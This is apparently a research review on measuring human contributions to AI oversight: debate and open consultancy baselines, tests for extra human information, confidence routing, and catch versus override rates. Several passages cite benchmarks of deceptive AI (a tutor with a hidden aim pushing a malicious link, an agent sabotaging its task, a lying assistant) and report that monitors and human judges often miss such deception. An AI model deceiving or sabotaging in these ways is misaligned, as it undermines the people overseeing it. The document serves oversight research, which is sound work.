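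I wouldn't read much into the close match. The calculation assumes that the model does equally well on questions people know and questions they don't, but the easy questions are probably easy for both. The calculation also matches the result on QuALITY, where the turn counts give no hint of the rule. It predicts between 72% and 77%, and the observed score was 76.8%. People alone scored well above the 25% expected from guessing, so they did find some answers in five minutes of skimming. We can't tell from total scores whether the participants cross-examined the model or worked around it.

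### An experiment with little human knowledge

Recchia and colleagues ran a new experiment with questions that most participants would be unable to answer themselves. They recruited 192 people online and gave each of them four two-option questions, one each on contract law, evidence law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, a constructed language. For every participant, OpenAI's GPT-3.5 had answered exactly three of the four correctly in advance. Participants knew only that the model was usually but not always right.

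Each participant stated a probability for each answer, chatted with the model, and then stated new probabilities. The instructions included techniques that Bowman's participants had recommended, such as resets and separate true-or-false questions. Half of the participants also read two arguments written by the model, one for each answer, before chatting.

The researchers had predicted that people with the model would beat the model, but those people did worse. They were right on 55% of the questions before the chat and 71% afterwards, and they would have scored 75% by always accepting the model's original answer. The four-point shortfall is statistically significant. Scoring 55% on two-option questions corresponds to knowing about a tenth of the answers, so the know-or-defer rule would have beaten copying by 2.5 points.

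The reported figures also allow a rough count of how many of the model's wrong answers people corrected and how many of its correct answers they lost. Each of the 192 participants faced one question that the model had answered wrong, and 72 of them got it right. On the 576 questions that the model had answered correctly, people ended up wrong on about 100.

People's judgment had some value, because they moved less towards the model's answer when it was wrong. Recchia and colleagues measured this in log-odds, the logarithm of p/(1 − p), where p is the probability that a person gives to the model's answer. The average shift was 1.51 when the model was right and 0.80 when it was wrong. Someone who starts at 50% would move to about 82% and 69% respectively, so people would still usually have accepted wrong answers.

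Reading arguments for both answers made people more sceptical in general. Their average shift towards the model's answer was 1.07, compared with 1.60 for people who saw no arguments. In an unplanned, exploratory analysis, they were also right more often when the model was wrong. The planned tests showed no overall benefit. People who had read the arguments scored 73%, statistically indistinguishable from the model's 75%, and the others scored 69%, clearly below it. The arguments also made people's stated probabilities less accurate. This makes sense because people who saw no arguments trusted the model more, and the model was usually right.

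The researchers then read all 72 conversations in which a person reached the right answer although the model had originally been wrong.

| How the person reached the right answer | Conversations |
|---|---|
| Drew out contradictions, or pieced the answer together from several replies | 40 |
| The model supported the right answer during the chat | 20 |
| Learned nothing useful from the model | 6 |
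| Seems to have entered the opposite of what they meant | 4 |
| Already knew the answer | 1 |
| Broke the rules and used an outside source | 1 |

The 40 conversations in the first row look like real checking. They cover about a fifth of the 192 questions the model had got wrong. Only one person reported knowing the answer beforehand, so prior knowledge can't explain many of them.

In the 20 conversations where the model switched to the right answer, the person mainly repeated or rephrased the question. Chang and colleagues found the same thing on a larger scale. On questions that GPT-4o nearly always got wrong alone but that people answered correctly with its help, GPT-4o had supplied the right answer in 49% of the conversations. Rephrasing can also lead to wrong answers. On questions that GPT-4o always got right alone, people who ended up wrong had received the right answer from it only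 36% of the time. Many had asked a slightly different question or left out a detail that the problem needed. On the mathematics questions, people working with GPT-4o were less accurate than GPT-4o alone when it was allowed to answer in free text.

Recchia's team found a case of this while calculating bonuses. They gave GPT-3.5 a transcript from each participant and told it to imitate that person's questioning on 72 new problems, on which it normally scored 75%. When it imitated one participant, it scored 84.9%. The researchers think the long exchanges simply gave the model more steps in which to correct itself, and a model could do that without a person. The higher score therefore may not reflect a rare talent for questioning.

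The experiment fits the idea that people's knowledge drove the gain on MMLU, since the gain disappeared when they had little knowledge to bring. But other differences between the experiments may also have affected the results. Bowman's participants answered 100 questions with the model and saw the right answer after each one, while the participants in this experiment answered four and saw no answers. They spent a median of seven minutes on each question, in subjects where they may not have known what to ask.

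### Why the baseline should be open consultancy

If people can beat the AI without checking it, beating the AI is too weak a test of an oversight method. Recchia and colleagues, like Roger, propose comparing new methods with open consultancy. This baseline is harder to beat because the judges in both arms bring the same knowledge. A person who knows 30% of the answers can use that knowledge just as well in open consultancy as in debate, so prior knowledge alone can't put debate ahead.

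The invented team from earlier shows how much the choice of baseline matters. Suppose the same people judge debates and get 80% right.

| Baseline | Baseline score | Result for debate at 80% |
|---|---|---|
| Assigned consultancy, judge answers or defers | 65% | 15 points better |
| AI alone | 75% | 5 points better |
| Open consultancy, judge answers or defers | 82.5% | 2.5 points worse |

Debate compares very well with assigned consultancy, where deferring to the AI is no better than guessing. But a person outside the laboratory could have done better than the debate judge by asking the AI for its own answer.

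Open consultancy can be made even harder to beat. Roger's original proposal, *Open consultancy*, proposes that developers train the AI to give the most convincing answers and justifications it can, using the evaluator's belief in the answer as the reward. Kenton and colleagues and Recchia's team both used models without that extra training, so a method that beat their version might not beat Roger's.

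The baseline is also limited, as a commenter on Kenton and colleagues' study pointed out, because open consultancy is meant to extract what a model believes, not to catch its mistakes. A method could have lower total accuracy than open consultancy and still be worth having if it caught the few errors that mattered most. This becomes more likely as AI improves, because an oversight method then has very little room to raise total accuracy.

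Recchia and colleagues wrote that they knew of no published test with human judges in which any method had beaten open consultancy with a frontier model as the consultant. In their own second experiment, the AI suggested points for people to research online, and this didn't beat open consultancy either. There still appears to be no such result. *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, which summarised the debate experiments in September 2026, describes debate's advantage as one over assigned consultancy. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* found that debate beat consultancy with human judges, but that consultancy was also assigned.

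The same is true of the experiment by Carro and colleagues from October 2026. People who read a debate improved from 41.3% to 57.6%, while people who questioned an assigned consultant fell from 51.3% to 48.8%. The experiment had no open consultancy arm, but it gives some idea of how one would have turned out. Claude Sonnet 4, a weaker model than the debaters, picked the right statement about 85% of the time before reading any debate. People who asked Sonnet 4 and believed it would probably have done much better than the people who judged the debates.

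## Does the human know anything that the AI does not?

A person can make an AI's answers more accurate only if they have information about the truth that the AI's output lacks. The know-or-defer rule works because the person knows some answers that the AI gets wrong. Researchers can test for such information before people work with the AI. They collect judgments from people who haven't seen the AI's output, then check whether the judgments and the output together predict the right answer better than the output alone.

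### Less accurate people can still add information

Comparing the person's accuracy with the AI's doesn't settle the question. Alur, Laine and colleagues (2023), in *Auditing for Human Expertise*, explain why with a simple model:

outcome = X + U + noise

In medicine, X might be the data in a patient's chart and U something the patient tells the doctor. An algorithm has only X but uses it precisely. The doctor uses both X and U, but notes only whether each is high or low and is a little inconsistent. The algorithm can easily be more accurate, even though the doctor's forecasts contain information about U that no algorithm restricted to X could supply. The algorithm could also be more accurate than a doctor who ignored U and added nothing, so a doctor's lower accuracy doesn't tell us whether the doctor's forecasts add information.

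The doctor adds nothing if, among cases with the same X, the doctor's forecasts are unrelated to the outcomes. Statisticians write this as Y ⊥ Ŷ | X, where Y is the outcome and Ŷ is the doctor's forecast.

X can be everything the algorithm takes in, or only its final prediction. If X is the full input, a positive result means that the person has information no algorithm could get from that input. A positive result with only the prediction as X means that the person has information missing from this particular algorithm's prediction, though a better algorithm might make that information redundant. The prediction is often the more practical choice for language models, because two long documents are almost never alike.

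The information also has to be about the truth. Xie, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Human Contribution in AI-Assisted Content Generation*, measure how much of a text's information came from the person. They divide the information that the human input shares with the finished text by the total information in the text. This is useful for questions of authorship, but it measures influence, not correctness. Someone who tells a chatbot to defend a false claim and supplies all the details has a large share of the resulting text despite having made it wrong, while a reviewer who carefully checks a correct answer and leaves it unchanged has no measurable share.

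### The swapping test

Alur and colleagues' test needs only past cases with known outcomes and the human forecasts for them.

1. Pair up cases that look the same to the algorithm, or as nearly the same as possible.
2. Count the errors in the real human forecasts.
3. Toss a coin for each pair. On heads, swap the two human forecasts. Count the errors again.
4. Repeat the coin tosses many times, and work out how often the shuffled forecasts beat the real ones, counting a tie as half.

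If the person has no extra information, shuffling their forecasts among cases that the algorithm can't tell apart should make little difference to accuracy. If shuffling nearly always makes the forecasts worse, the person could tell those cases apart.

Suppose an AI fact-checker gives two sentences the same 30% chance of being false. One of them is false, and a reviewer working without the AI flags only that one. Swapping the reviewer's two verdicts would make both wrong. But if the reviewer had flagged both sentences, or if both were true, swapping would leave the number of errors unchanged, and the pair would give no evidence about whether the reviewer knows something the AI does not.

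Now take 20 pairs, of which 14 are uninformative in this way. In the other six, the reviewer flagged the right sentence five times and the wrong one once. Six coin tosses can come out in 64 equally likely ways:

| Pairs right after shuffling | Number of ways | Compared with the real verdicts |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 1 | Better |
| 5 | 6 | Tie |
| 4 or fewer | 57 | Worse |

(1 + ½ × 6) / 64 ≈ 6.3%

A reviewer with no extra information would do this well about 6% of the time, which just misses the usual 5% threshold. If the reviewer had been right about all six pairs, the figure would be 0.8%.

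### Physicians and a nine-item score

Alur and colleagues applied the test to 3,617 patients who came to three emergency departments with bleeding in the digestive tract. Physicians decide whether to admit these patients, and a standard tool, the Glasgow-Blatchford score, estimates their risk from nine facts such as pulse and blood pressure. The researchers counted an admission as right if the patient needed an urgent procedure to stop the bleeding or died within 30 days, and a discharge as wrong if the patient died or returned to hospital within 30 days.

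| Who is admitted | Share admitted | Accuracy | High-risk patients admitted | Other patients sent home |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physicians' own decisions | 86% | 55% | 99% | 24% |
| Everyone with a score above 1 | 80% | 60% | 98% | 33% |
| Everyone with a score above 7 | 40% | 79% | 73% | 84% |

Admitting every patient with a score above 1 was more accurate than the physicians and missed only slightly more high-risk patients. From these figures alone, one might conclude that the physicians had nothing to add.

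The swapping test gave a different result. Among 1,000 pairs of patients who matched exactly on all nine facts, swapping the physicians' decisions would have added errors in 42 pairs and removed them in two. Fewer than one in 1,000 shuffles did as well as the real decisions. With only 100 pairs, the split was five to one, as in the invented example, and 6.1% of shuffles did as well. The physicians must have used something outside the score. They may have considered whether the patient takes blood thinners, which make bleeding worse but aren't included in the score.

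The result shows that the physicians had extra information, but it doesn't show that they had much. Only 44 of the 1,000 pairs were informative, mostly because physicians admitted nearly everyone. The admission decision may also have affected the outcome, since a patient has to be in hospital to get an urgent procedure there. Alur and colleagues argue that this is a small problem because a different specialist usually decides on the procedure and the data include patients who were sent home and came back.

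Matching has to be very close. If two patients differ slightly on the nine facts, the physician may simply be responding to that difference, which the algorithm can see too. For a test at significance level α, with L pairs and K shuffles, the chance of a false positive is at most

α + [1 − (1 − ε)^L] + 1/(K + 1)

where ε is how far the worst pair departs from a fair coin toss when the person has no extra information. Exact matches have an ε of zero. With 100 pairs and an ε of only 0.001, the middle term is already 9.5 percentage points. A negative result is weak evidence too, because the test can miss real information when there are few informative pairs.

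### Finding the cases where a person helps

The swapping test gives one result for a whole set of cases. *Human Expertise in Algorithmic Prediction* (Alur, Raghavan and Shah, 2024) presents a method for finding the cases where human judgment helps, without needing matching pairs. The method sorts cases into "algorithmically indistinguishable" groups, within which no algorithm of a chosen type can do much to predict the outcome. The researchers then check whether human forecasts predict outcomes inside each group, and use the forecasts only in the groups where they do.

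Suppose half of the patients in one group have a partly collapsed lung, and every available algorithm gives each of them a probability of about 50%. The average squared error of that prediction is 0.25. A physician says "yes" for half of the group and is right 70% of the time. If we now predict 70% after a "yes" and 30% after a "no", the error falls to

0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7² = 0.21

Alur, Raghavan and Shah prove a general version of this result. In any such group, a simple formula that uses only the human forecast beats every algorithm of the chosen type by at least four times the squared covariance between forecast and outcome, minus a small allowance for imperfect grouping. In the example the covariance is 0.1, so the guaranteed gain is 0.04, the same as the gain we found.

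On real chest X-rays, algorithms were better than physicians on average, but physicians' judgment improved the predictions for groups containing nearly 30% of patients. The researchers could identify these groups in advance. Human judgment also added a lot when several algorithms agreed, so agreement between AI systems is poor evidence that a person has nothing to contribute.

### What a positive test leaves open

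Both methods use a formula to combine the AI's answers with forecasts that people made without seeing them, so a positive result doesn't show that an assisted judge will use the same information. A physician who would have admitted a patient because of their medication might see a low risk score and send them home. Alur and colleagues therefore describe extra human information as necessary but not sufficient for complementarity.

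The person's information may also be too weak to change any decisions. For example, if the AI is right on 90% of yes-or-no questions and the person on 60%, with independent mistakes, then the AI is right 93% of the time when they agree and 86% of the time when they disagree. The AI's answer is more likely to be right in both cases, so although the person's answer helps us judge how much to trust the AI, it can't raise accuracy unless something else shows when the person is right.

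### The region where only the human is right

The most that a person could add by replacing the AI's answers is the share of items on which the person is right and the AI is wrong:

best possible accuracy = AI's accuracy + share where only the human is right

Reaching this limit would take a perfect router, meaning a rule that always picks the right answer when either party has it. Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, measured the region on 3,957 items, including transcripts that might show deception and plans that might be unsafe. Committees of three unassisted people were right on 62.5% of items and Sonnet, an Anthropic model, on 65.3%. Only the people were right on 12.7%, so a perfect router would have scored 78.0%. (The researchers had picked tasks on which AI accuracy was below 70% in screening, which leaves more room for people than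 an easier set would.)

Some of the questions that the human gets right and the AI gets wrong will be lucky guesses. If an AI is right on 80% of yes-or-no questions, someone who answers by tossing a coin will be right on half of the AI's errors, or 10% of all questions. No router could exploit this, because the lucky tosses look just like the unlucky ones. On yes-or-no questions, a person with real information disagrees with the AI more often when it is wrong than when it is right, while the coin-tosser disagrees half the time in both cases.

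By that standard, Shi and colleagues' raters had some information. They disagreed with Sonnet on at least 36.7% of the items it got wrong, since they answered that share correctly, and on about 24% of the items it got right. These figures pool very different tasks, so the comparison is rough. Sonnet's mistakes also overlapped more with those of Google's Gemini than the raters' mistakes did with either model's, which suggests that a second AI could not fully replace the raters.

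### Why routing by confidence gained so little

Without an answer key, a router needs some other sign of who is right. Confidence-based routing uses the AI's answer where the AI is confident and a human's answer elsewhere. The simplest version sets one threshold for the AI's confidence, such as 70%. A stricter version uses the human's answer only if the AI's confidence is low and the human's is high.

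*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 1,886 items covering specialist knowledge, fact-finding, long texts and deception. The AI was GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model, which answered each item 20 times and gave its most common answer. About 420 people recruited online supplied at least three answers per item, with confidence ratings. The researchers dropped 300 items that the AI found too easy, set the thresholds on 40% of the rest, and tested the routers on the remaining 952.

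The table compares the AI with the majority answer of the human raters and with the two-threshold router.

| Task | Items | People | AI | Routed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factual questions needing a search | 180 | 69.4% | 86.7% | 88.3% |
| Long stories (QuALITY) | 180 | 61.1% | 80.6% | 80.6% |
| Reasoning problems (BIG-Bench) | 232 | 29.7% | 61.6% | 61.6% |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA) | 88 | 44.3% | 68.2% | 69.3% |
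| Humanity's Last Exam | 88 | 12.5% | 19.3% | 19.3% |
| Tutor with a hidden aim (Hidden Agenda) | 60 | 83.3% | 81.7% | 81.7% |
| Agent that may be sabotaging its task (SHADE-Arena) | 64 | 42.2% | 57.8% | 57.8% |
| Assistant that may be lying (Web of Lies) | 60 | 73.3% | 81.7% | 81.7% |
| All | 952 | 49.9% | 68.9% | 69.3% |

The overall gain of 0.4 points amounts to four questions, three from the search task and one from graduate-level science. The study had almost no chance of distinguishing a gain that small from zero. The figure is also slightly inflated, because Xu and colleagues tried several routers and reported the one that scored best on the test items.

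The human was right and the AI wrong on 8.9% of items, so even a perfect router would have reached only about 78% accuracy. The routers gained almost none of those 8.9 points over the AI alone. They used the AI's answer on 93% to 99% of items, which was sensible because the AI was 19 points more accurate than the people.

On the deception tasks, the AI's confidence contained no information about whether it was right. Xu and colleagues measured this with AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence score than a randomly chosen wrong one. All of the dozens of confidence measures they tried scored 0.5, the same as chance. Rescaling can correct scores that are uniformly too high, but it can't separate right answers from wrong ones if their scores are similar. On the sabotage transcripts, the AI was highly confident but wrong about 40% of the time.

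On other tasks, low AI confidence picked out the AI's errors fairly well, but people also found those questions hard. On the 122 test items where the AI was least confident, the AI scored 37.7% and the human majority scored 35.2%. A useful router has to find questions that are hard for the AI but easier for people, and the AI's confidence doesn't measure how hard a question is for people.

People and the AI seemed to catch different things, which a better router might use. In the hidden-agenda conversations, people noticed attempts to extract someone's email address, while the AI noticed suspicious links. In the sabotage transcripts, people caught familiar kinds of fraud, and the AI caught actions that departed from detailed instructions. People and the AI disagreed on 60% of these transcripts, which Xu and colleagues see as a great opportunity. That figure is weaker evidence than it looks,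 because the question was yes or no, so random guesses would have disagreed with the AI about half the time, and the people scored below 50%.

The raters in the human-alone arm may also have had help from AI. They could use the internet and other AI tools, provided they didn't rely on AI alone. If some of them looked up answers with a chatbot, their mistakes would resemble the AI's, and the region would look smaller than it is for people working by themselves. The raters were also not specialists, and experts might have known far more of the science answers.

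Better models of confidence haven't solved the problem so far. Shi and colleagues tested 260 combinations of task, confidence measure and human–AI pairing. Even when they chose the best router for each combination after seeing the test results, the average was 0.3 points below the better of the human and AI answers. Jain and colleagues had earlier improved accuracy by routing on a single fact-checking task, so the method can work. But neither of the broader studies found a consistent benefit.

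### Showing people the AI's best guesses

Xu and colleagues also tried helping people with the questions the AI was least confident about. New participants saw the AI's two most likely answers, each with a short explanation, before giving their own. Individual accuracy on the 122 test items rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, just above the AI's 37.7%.

| AI's own answer | Items | People unaided | People with two suggestions | Change |
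|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 46 | 43.5% | 60.9% | +17.4 |
| Wrong | 76 | 19.3% | 24.6% | +5.3 |
| All | 122 | 28.4% | 38.3% | +9.9 |

About two-thirds of the improvement came from items that the AI had already answered correctly. The gain on the other items was not statistically significant. People accepted an AI suggestion 77% of the time when the AI's answer was right and 61% of the time when it was wrong, so they had a limited ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. With so few items, the difference between the two gains could be partly due to chance.

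Shi and colleagues' larger experiment produced a clearer and more worrying result. Showing people up to three candidate answers barely changed their overall accuracy, from 62.5% to 61.7%, but on the items that Sonnet got wrong, the committees' accuracy fell from 36.7% to 20.6%. Unaided people gave many right answers that were missing when people saw the AI's suggestions, and a test on unassisted forecasts can't detect that kind of loss. The researchers did not treat this as a clean causal comparison, but a drop of 16 points is hard to dismiss.

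People can also lose the chance to use what they know. In another of Xu and colleagues' designs, the AI split each question into smaller ones and passed on those it was unsure about. In one conversation, a gardening tutor tried to get a user to click on a malicious link. The AI turned this into ten questions about weeds, ground cover and cats, none of them about whether the tutor was behaving suspiciously. This method got every deception item in the low-confidence test set wrong, including four on which the majority of unaided people had been right every time.

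### Judging research proposals

Experts still seem to be ahead of AI in judging which AI safety research is worth doing. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested this with 92 pairs of research proposals written by Claude Opus 4.6. The task was to pick the proposal in each pair that an experienced researcher had preferred. The best model tested, Anthropic's Fable 5, was right 60% of the time, and nearly all the others were statistically indistinguishable from guessing. Human researchers were right an estimated 77% of the time.

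Anthropic's Opus 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol were among the best models on general tests of AI agents, but they scored near chance on this task. With 92 pairs, luck alone can move a score by about ten points, so small differences between models mean little.

The human figure measures agreement between researchers. Ten researchers scored proposals from 1 to 5, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. Each pair of proposals in the benchmark has a label from one researcher who was strongly confident and scored the two proposals at least two points apart. To estimate human performance, Baig and colleagues drew a score for each proposal at random from researchers who had not discussed it with the one who set the label, and checked whether the higher score went to the same proposal. Agreement was 83% where another researcher had scored both proposals, but only 50 pairs allowed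 that comparison.

The labels are preferences, and nobody carried out the proposals to see which would have produced better research. Researchers who share a training and a professional circle might agree for reasons that have little to do with quality. Baig and colleagues also kept the kinds of judgment on which people tended to agree, and agreement before any discussion or filtering was only 53%. One commenter on *TASTE* estimated that researchers had spent about ten minutes on each proposal and objected that neither the researchers nor the models had enough time or resources to form a considered opinion.

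Some of the models' trouble may also be easy to fix. Each proposal answered a question about what research would help with some problem. The instructions told judges not to focus on how well the proposal answered its question, but models often did. Fable 5 reached 69% on the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions, where this mattered less.

*InsightPro* (2026) found no such gap on a related task. Three experts scored 72 AI-generated research ideas from 12 fields. The average correlation between the experts' scores was 0.57, and the correlation between GPT-6 Astra's scores and theirs was 0.59. The exception was soundness, where the model agreed with the experts less than they agreed with one another, though the experts also agreed least on this quality.

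## Does the judge catch the AI's errors without overturning its correct answers?

A judge who knows something the AI doesn't still has to use that knowledge on the items the AI got wrong. Total accuracy combines the errors the judge corrects with the correct answers the judge overturns, so researchers need to score verdicts on the AI's correct and incorrect answers separately.

### Accuracy split by whether the AI was right

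The catch rate, c, is the share of the AI's wrong answers on which the judge's final verdict is right. The wrongful override rate, o, is the share of the AI's right answers on which the final verdict is wrong. If the AI's accuracy is a, then

assisted accuracy = a(1 − o) + (1 − a)c

Here a(1 − o) is the share of items on which the AI was right and the judge's verdict was too, and (1 − a)c is the share on which the judge corrected an error. Subtracting a gives the marginal human contribution:

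marginal human contribution = (1 − a)c − a·o

The judge therefore improves on the AI only if (1 − a)c is greater than a·o. If the AI is right 90% of the time, 0.1c has to exceed 0.9o, so the catch rate must be more than nine times the wrongful override rate.

| AI accuracy | Catch rate must exceed the override rate by a factor of | Break-even override rate for a judge who catches half of the errors |
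|---|---|---|
| 70% | 2.3 | 21.4% |
| 80% | 4 | 12.5% |
| 90% | 9 | 5.6% |
| 95% | 19 | 2.6% |
| 99% | 99 | 0.5% |

In the chat experiment by Recchia's team, the model was right 75% of the time, so to be more accurate than the model alone, people had to catch its errors at more than three times the rate at which they overturned its correct answers. They caught 37.5% of its errors and overturned about 17% of its correct answers, a ratio of only 2.2.

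Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2025), in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*, work out what follows for yes-or-no decisions. A judge who can't tell the AI's right answers from its wrong ones rejects both equally often, so c equals o. This judge can never be expected to beat an AI that is better than chance. For example, if the AI is right 70% of the time and the judge accepts a random 70% of its answers, the judge's accuracy is

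0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 58%

Accepting everything would have given 70%.

A judge who catches every one of the AI's errors can still lower accuracy by rejecting too many correct answers. If a judge rejects 25 of every 100 answers from a 90% accurate AI, at most 10 of those rejections correct errors and at least 15 overturn correct answers. Schoeffer and colleagues show that on yes-or-no decisions, a judge has to accept more than a fraction 2a − 1 of the AI's answers, where a is the AI's accuracy, to have any chance of improving on it. This threshold is 40% for a 70% accurate AI and 80% for a 90% accurate one.

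### What the judge thought before seeing the AI's answer

The catch rate doesn't show whether a judge resisted the AI's bad advice or never read it. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, therefore ask people for an answer before and after they see the AI's. They define two measures:

relative AI reliance = wrong judges who switched to right advice ÷ all cases where the judge was wrong and the AI right

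relative self-reliance = right judges who kept their answer against wrong advice ÷ all cases where the judge was right and the AI wrong

In one study, 199 people judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake. One group saw only the AI's answer, and the other also saw which words had influenced it.

| | Answer only | Answer and highlighted words |
|---|---|---|
| Relative AI reliance | 30% | 39% |
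| Relative self-reliance | 72% | 69% |
| Right judges who switched to wrong advice | 28% | 31% |

The last row casts doubt on Schemmer and colleagues' interpretation of the 72% as a sign that people could recognise wrong advice. Without the highlighted words, people switched to the AI's answer 30% of the time when it was right and 28% when it was wrong, so they mostly kept their own answers whatever the quality of the advice. With highlighted words, the figures were 39% and 31%. This is better evidence that people could tell right advice from wrong, although the rise in AI reliance was only just statistically significant.

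A much larger collection of data suggests that people have a modest ability to tell good AI advice from bad. In *Beyond AI advice*, Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) analysed more than 41,000 judgments from ten datasets, including skin cancer diagnoses, deepfake videos and news headlines. The AI was right 77% of the time. When people initially disagreed with it, they switched to its answer in 34% of the cases where it was right and 20% of the cases where it was wrong.

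In other words, relative self-reliance was 80%, which sounds reassuring. But the measure includes only those AI errors on which the person started out right. Out of every 100 cases, the AI was wrong on about 23, and people's first answers were right on 13 of those. If people kept their answers whenever the AI agreed with them, we can calculate the two basic rates:

catch rate = (13 × 80%) ÷ 23 ≈ 45%

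wrongful override rate = (21 × 66%) ÷ 77 ≈ 18%

The 21 in the second line counts the cases where the AI was right and the person's first answer was wrong. People caught fewer than half of the AI's 23 errors because they had made the same mistake on about 10 of them. Relative self-reliance excludes these shared errors. The ratio of 45 to 18 is 2.5 to 1, below the 3.3 to 1 needed to match a 77% accurate AI, so by this estimate people did about 3.5 points worse than the AI alone.

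Berger and colleagues compared this kind of advice with a procedure in which a person and the AI answer independently, and another person decides if they disagree. They simulated the procedure using answers from people who hadn't seen the AI's advice. It was more accurate than advice in all ten datasets, by about 4.5 points overall, because it preserved more of the AI's right answers. However, it also let through more of the AI's errors, and was about 12 points less accurate on the items that the AI got wrong.

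Schoeffer and colleagues point out that people who give a first answer may become attached to it, and that in many real decisions people see the AI's recommendation from the start. The stubbornness in these experiments may partly come from being asked to answer first. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of how researchers measure reliance, adds that there is still little research on whether such measures are valid across domains.

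### Spotting errors and being ready to accept

One reviewer may catch more errors than another because they are better at recognising them, or simply because they reject more of everything. Signal detection theory separates these two explanations. Sensitivity is the ability to tell wrong outputs from right ones, and bias is a general readiness to accept or reject:

sensitivity (d′) = z(share of wrong outputs flagged) − z(share of right outputs flagged)

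bias = −½ × [z(share of wrong outputs flagged) + z(share of right outputs flagged)]

The function z converts a share into a position on a normal curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle, so z(50%) is 0 and z(10%) is −1.28. A sensitivity of zero means the reviewer flags right and wrong outputs equally often. With the formula written this way, a positive bias means the reviewer leans towards accepting outputs.

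In *EduPanel* (Dong, Lin and Lee, 2026), experts checked an AI's ratings of teaching videos. They flagged 44% of the errors the researchers had planted and 10% of the correct ratings.

sensitivity = −0.15 − (−1.28) = 1.13

bias = −½ × (−0.15 − 1.28) ≈ 0.72

These experts could tell right ratings from wrong ones to some extent, and they leaned towards accepting ratings. The table shows what would happen if their sensitivity stayed the same but they became more or less suspicious. It uses an invented yes-or-no task in which flagging an answer reverses it.

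| Reviewer | Errors caught | Right answers overturned | Accuracy if the AI is right 50% of the time | Accuracy if the AI is right 90% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No bias | 71% | 29% | 71% | 71% |
| Bias as in the experiment | 44% | 10% | 67% | 85% |
| Best bias for a 90% accurate AI | 8% | 0.6% | 54% | 90.3% |

When the AI is 90% accurate, the reviewer scores highest by letting through 92% of its errors. That reviewer beats the AI by only 0.3 points and would be hard to distinguish from someone who approved everything. If missing an error is worse than rejecting a right answer, the scoring rule should reflect that, and the reviewer will then score highest by rejecting more answers.

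Knowing which of the two is at fault also helps in choosing a remedy. In the hotel-review data that Berger and colleagues analysed, the AI was 87% accurate and people were right 51% of the time on their own, so people could have gained a lot just by accepting more advice. In a set of book reviews, where people were right 88% of the time and the AI 84%, accepting more or less advice would have helped little. People needed to get better at recognising when the AI was wrong.

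AI help can change a judge's bias while accuracy stays the same. Benk and Miller (2026), in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, gave 290 people sets of 16 words and asked whether a particular theme was present. Some people had no help, some saw recommendations from an AI that was right 70% of the time, and some could explore the evidence without a recommendation. Accuracy and sensitivity did not differ significantly between the groups. But people who saw recommendations needed less evidence to say that a theme was present, and in two of the three recommendation groups this threshold fell further as the session went on. People who explored the evidence without a recommendation kept about the same threshold as people without help. Those who knew more about the task had higher sensitivity, but their knowledge made no difference to their threshold. (Benk and Miller measured how well people detected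 themes, not AI errors, so their figures aren't comparable with those from the teaching videos.)

### How many AI errors an experiment needs

Only the AI's wrong answers tell us anything about the catch rate, and a good AI produces few of them. Suppose researchers want to know whether a new kind of assistance raises the catch rate from 20% to 30%. They want an 80% chance of detecting a rise of that size, at the usual 5% significance level. The standard formula gives the number of wrong answers that people in each arm must judge:

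n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.2 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.7) ÷ (0.3 − 0.2)² ≈ 290

To include 290 wrong answers, each arm needs about 2,900 judgments if the AI is 90% accurate and 14,500 if it is 98% accurate.

The formula assumes that every judgment is independent, but some judges are more careful than others, so verdicts from the same judge tend to be alike. If each judge sees m wrong answers and the correlation between their verdicts is ρ, the required number grows by a factor of

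1 + (m − 1)ρ

With ten wrong answers per judge and a correlation of 0.1, the factor is 1.9. Each arm then needs about 550 judgments of wrong answers, or 5,500 judgments in total.

Reusing the same items causes a similar problem. If 290 judgments cover only ten different AI errors, the result may depend on whether the assistance happens to help with those ten. Giving both arms the same items cancels out some of the differences in difficulty, but adding judges can't make up for having too few different errors.

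Total accuracy is an even less efficient way to detect the change. With a 90% accurate AI, raising the catch rate by ten points raises total accuracy by only one point. The fact-checking experiment in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025) had 16,000 judgments per condition and could reliably detect differences in total accuracy of 1.4 points or more. An experiment of that size with a 90% accurate AI might not detect the one-point gain in total accuracy, but its roughly 1,600 wrong AI answers per condition would probably be enough to detect the ten-point gain in the catch rate.

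Peh, Dodgson and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed*, describe the same difficulty in tests for job candidates who may use AI. They call the success rate of the best cheap strategy, such as sending in the AI's own answer, the item's "AI floor". The floor reduces how much the item reveals about the candidate, by a factor of

1 − AI floor ÷ candidate's chance of success

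If copying the AI's answer works 90% of the time and a candidate succeeds 95% of the time, the item gives about 5% as much information as it would if copying never worked. Peh and colleagues recommend running the AI on every item beforehand and keeping only those it can't pass alone.

### Planting errors

Researchers can get more wrong answers by selecting items the AI got wrong or by planting errors in its output. If half of the items contain an error, the experiment above needs 580 judgments per arm instead of 2,900, before adjusting for repeated judges and items.

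Schemmer and colleagues selected real AI errors. Their AI was 86% accurate, but each participant saw eight reviews that it had classified correctly and eight that it had not. Using real errors makes the test realistic, but selecting cases where the AI disagrees with the answer key also selects mistakes in the key. Agarwal and colleagues checked 20 statements on which GPT-5.6 Sol disagreed with their key and found that 12 of the labels were wrong or ambiguous. On such items, a judge who "misses" the AI's error may well be right. This problem gets worse as AI improves, because real errors become rarer while the mistakes in the key remain. If researchers plant the errors instead, they know what they changed.

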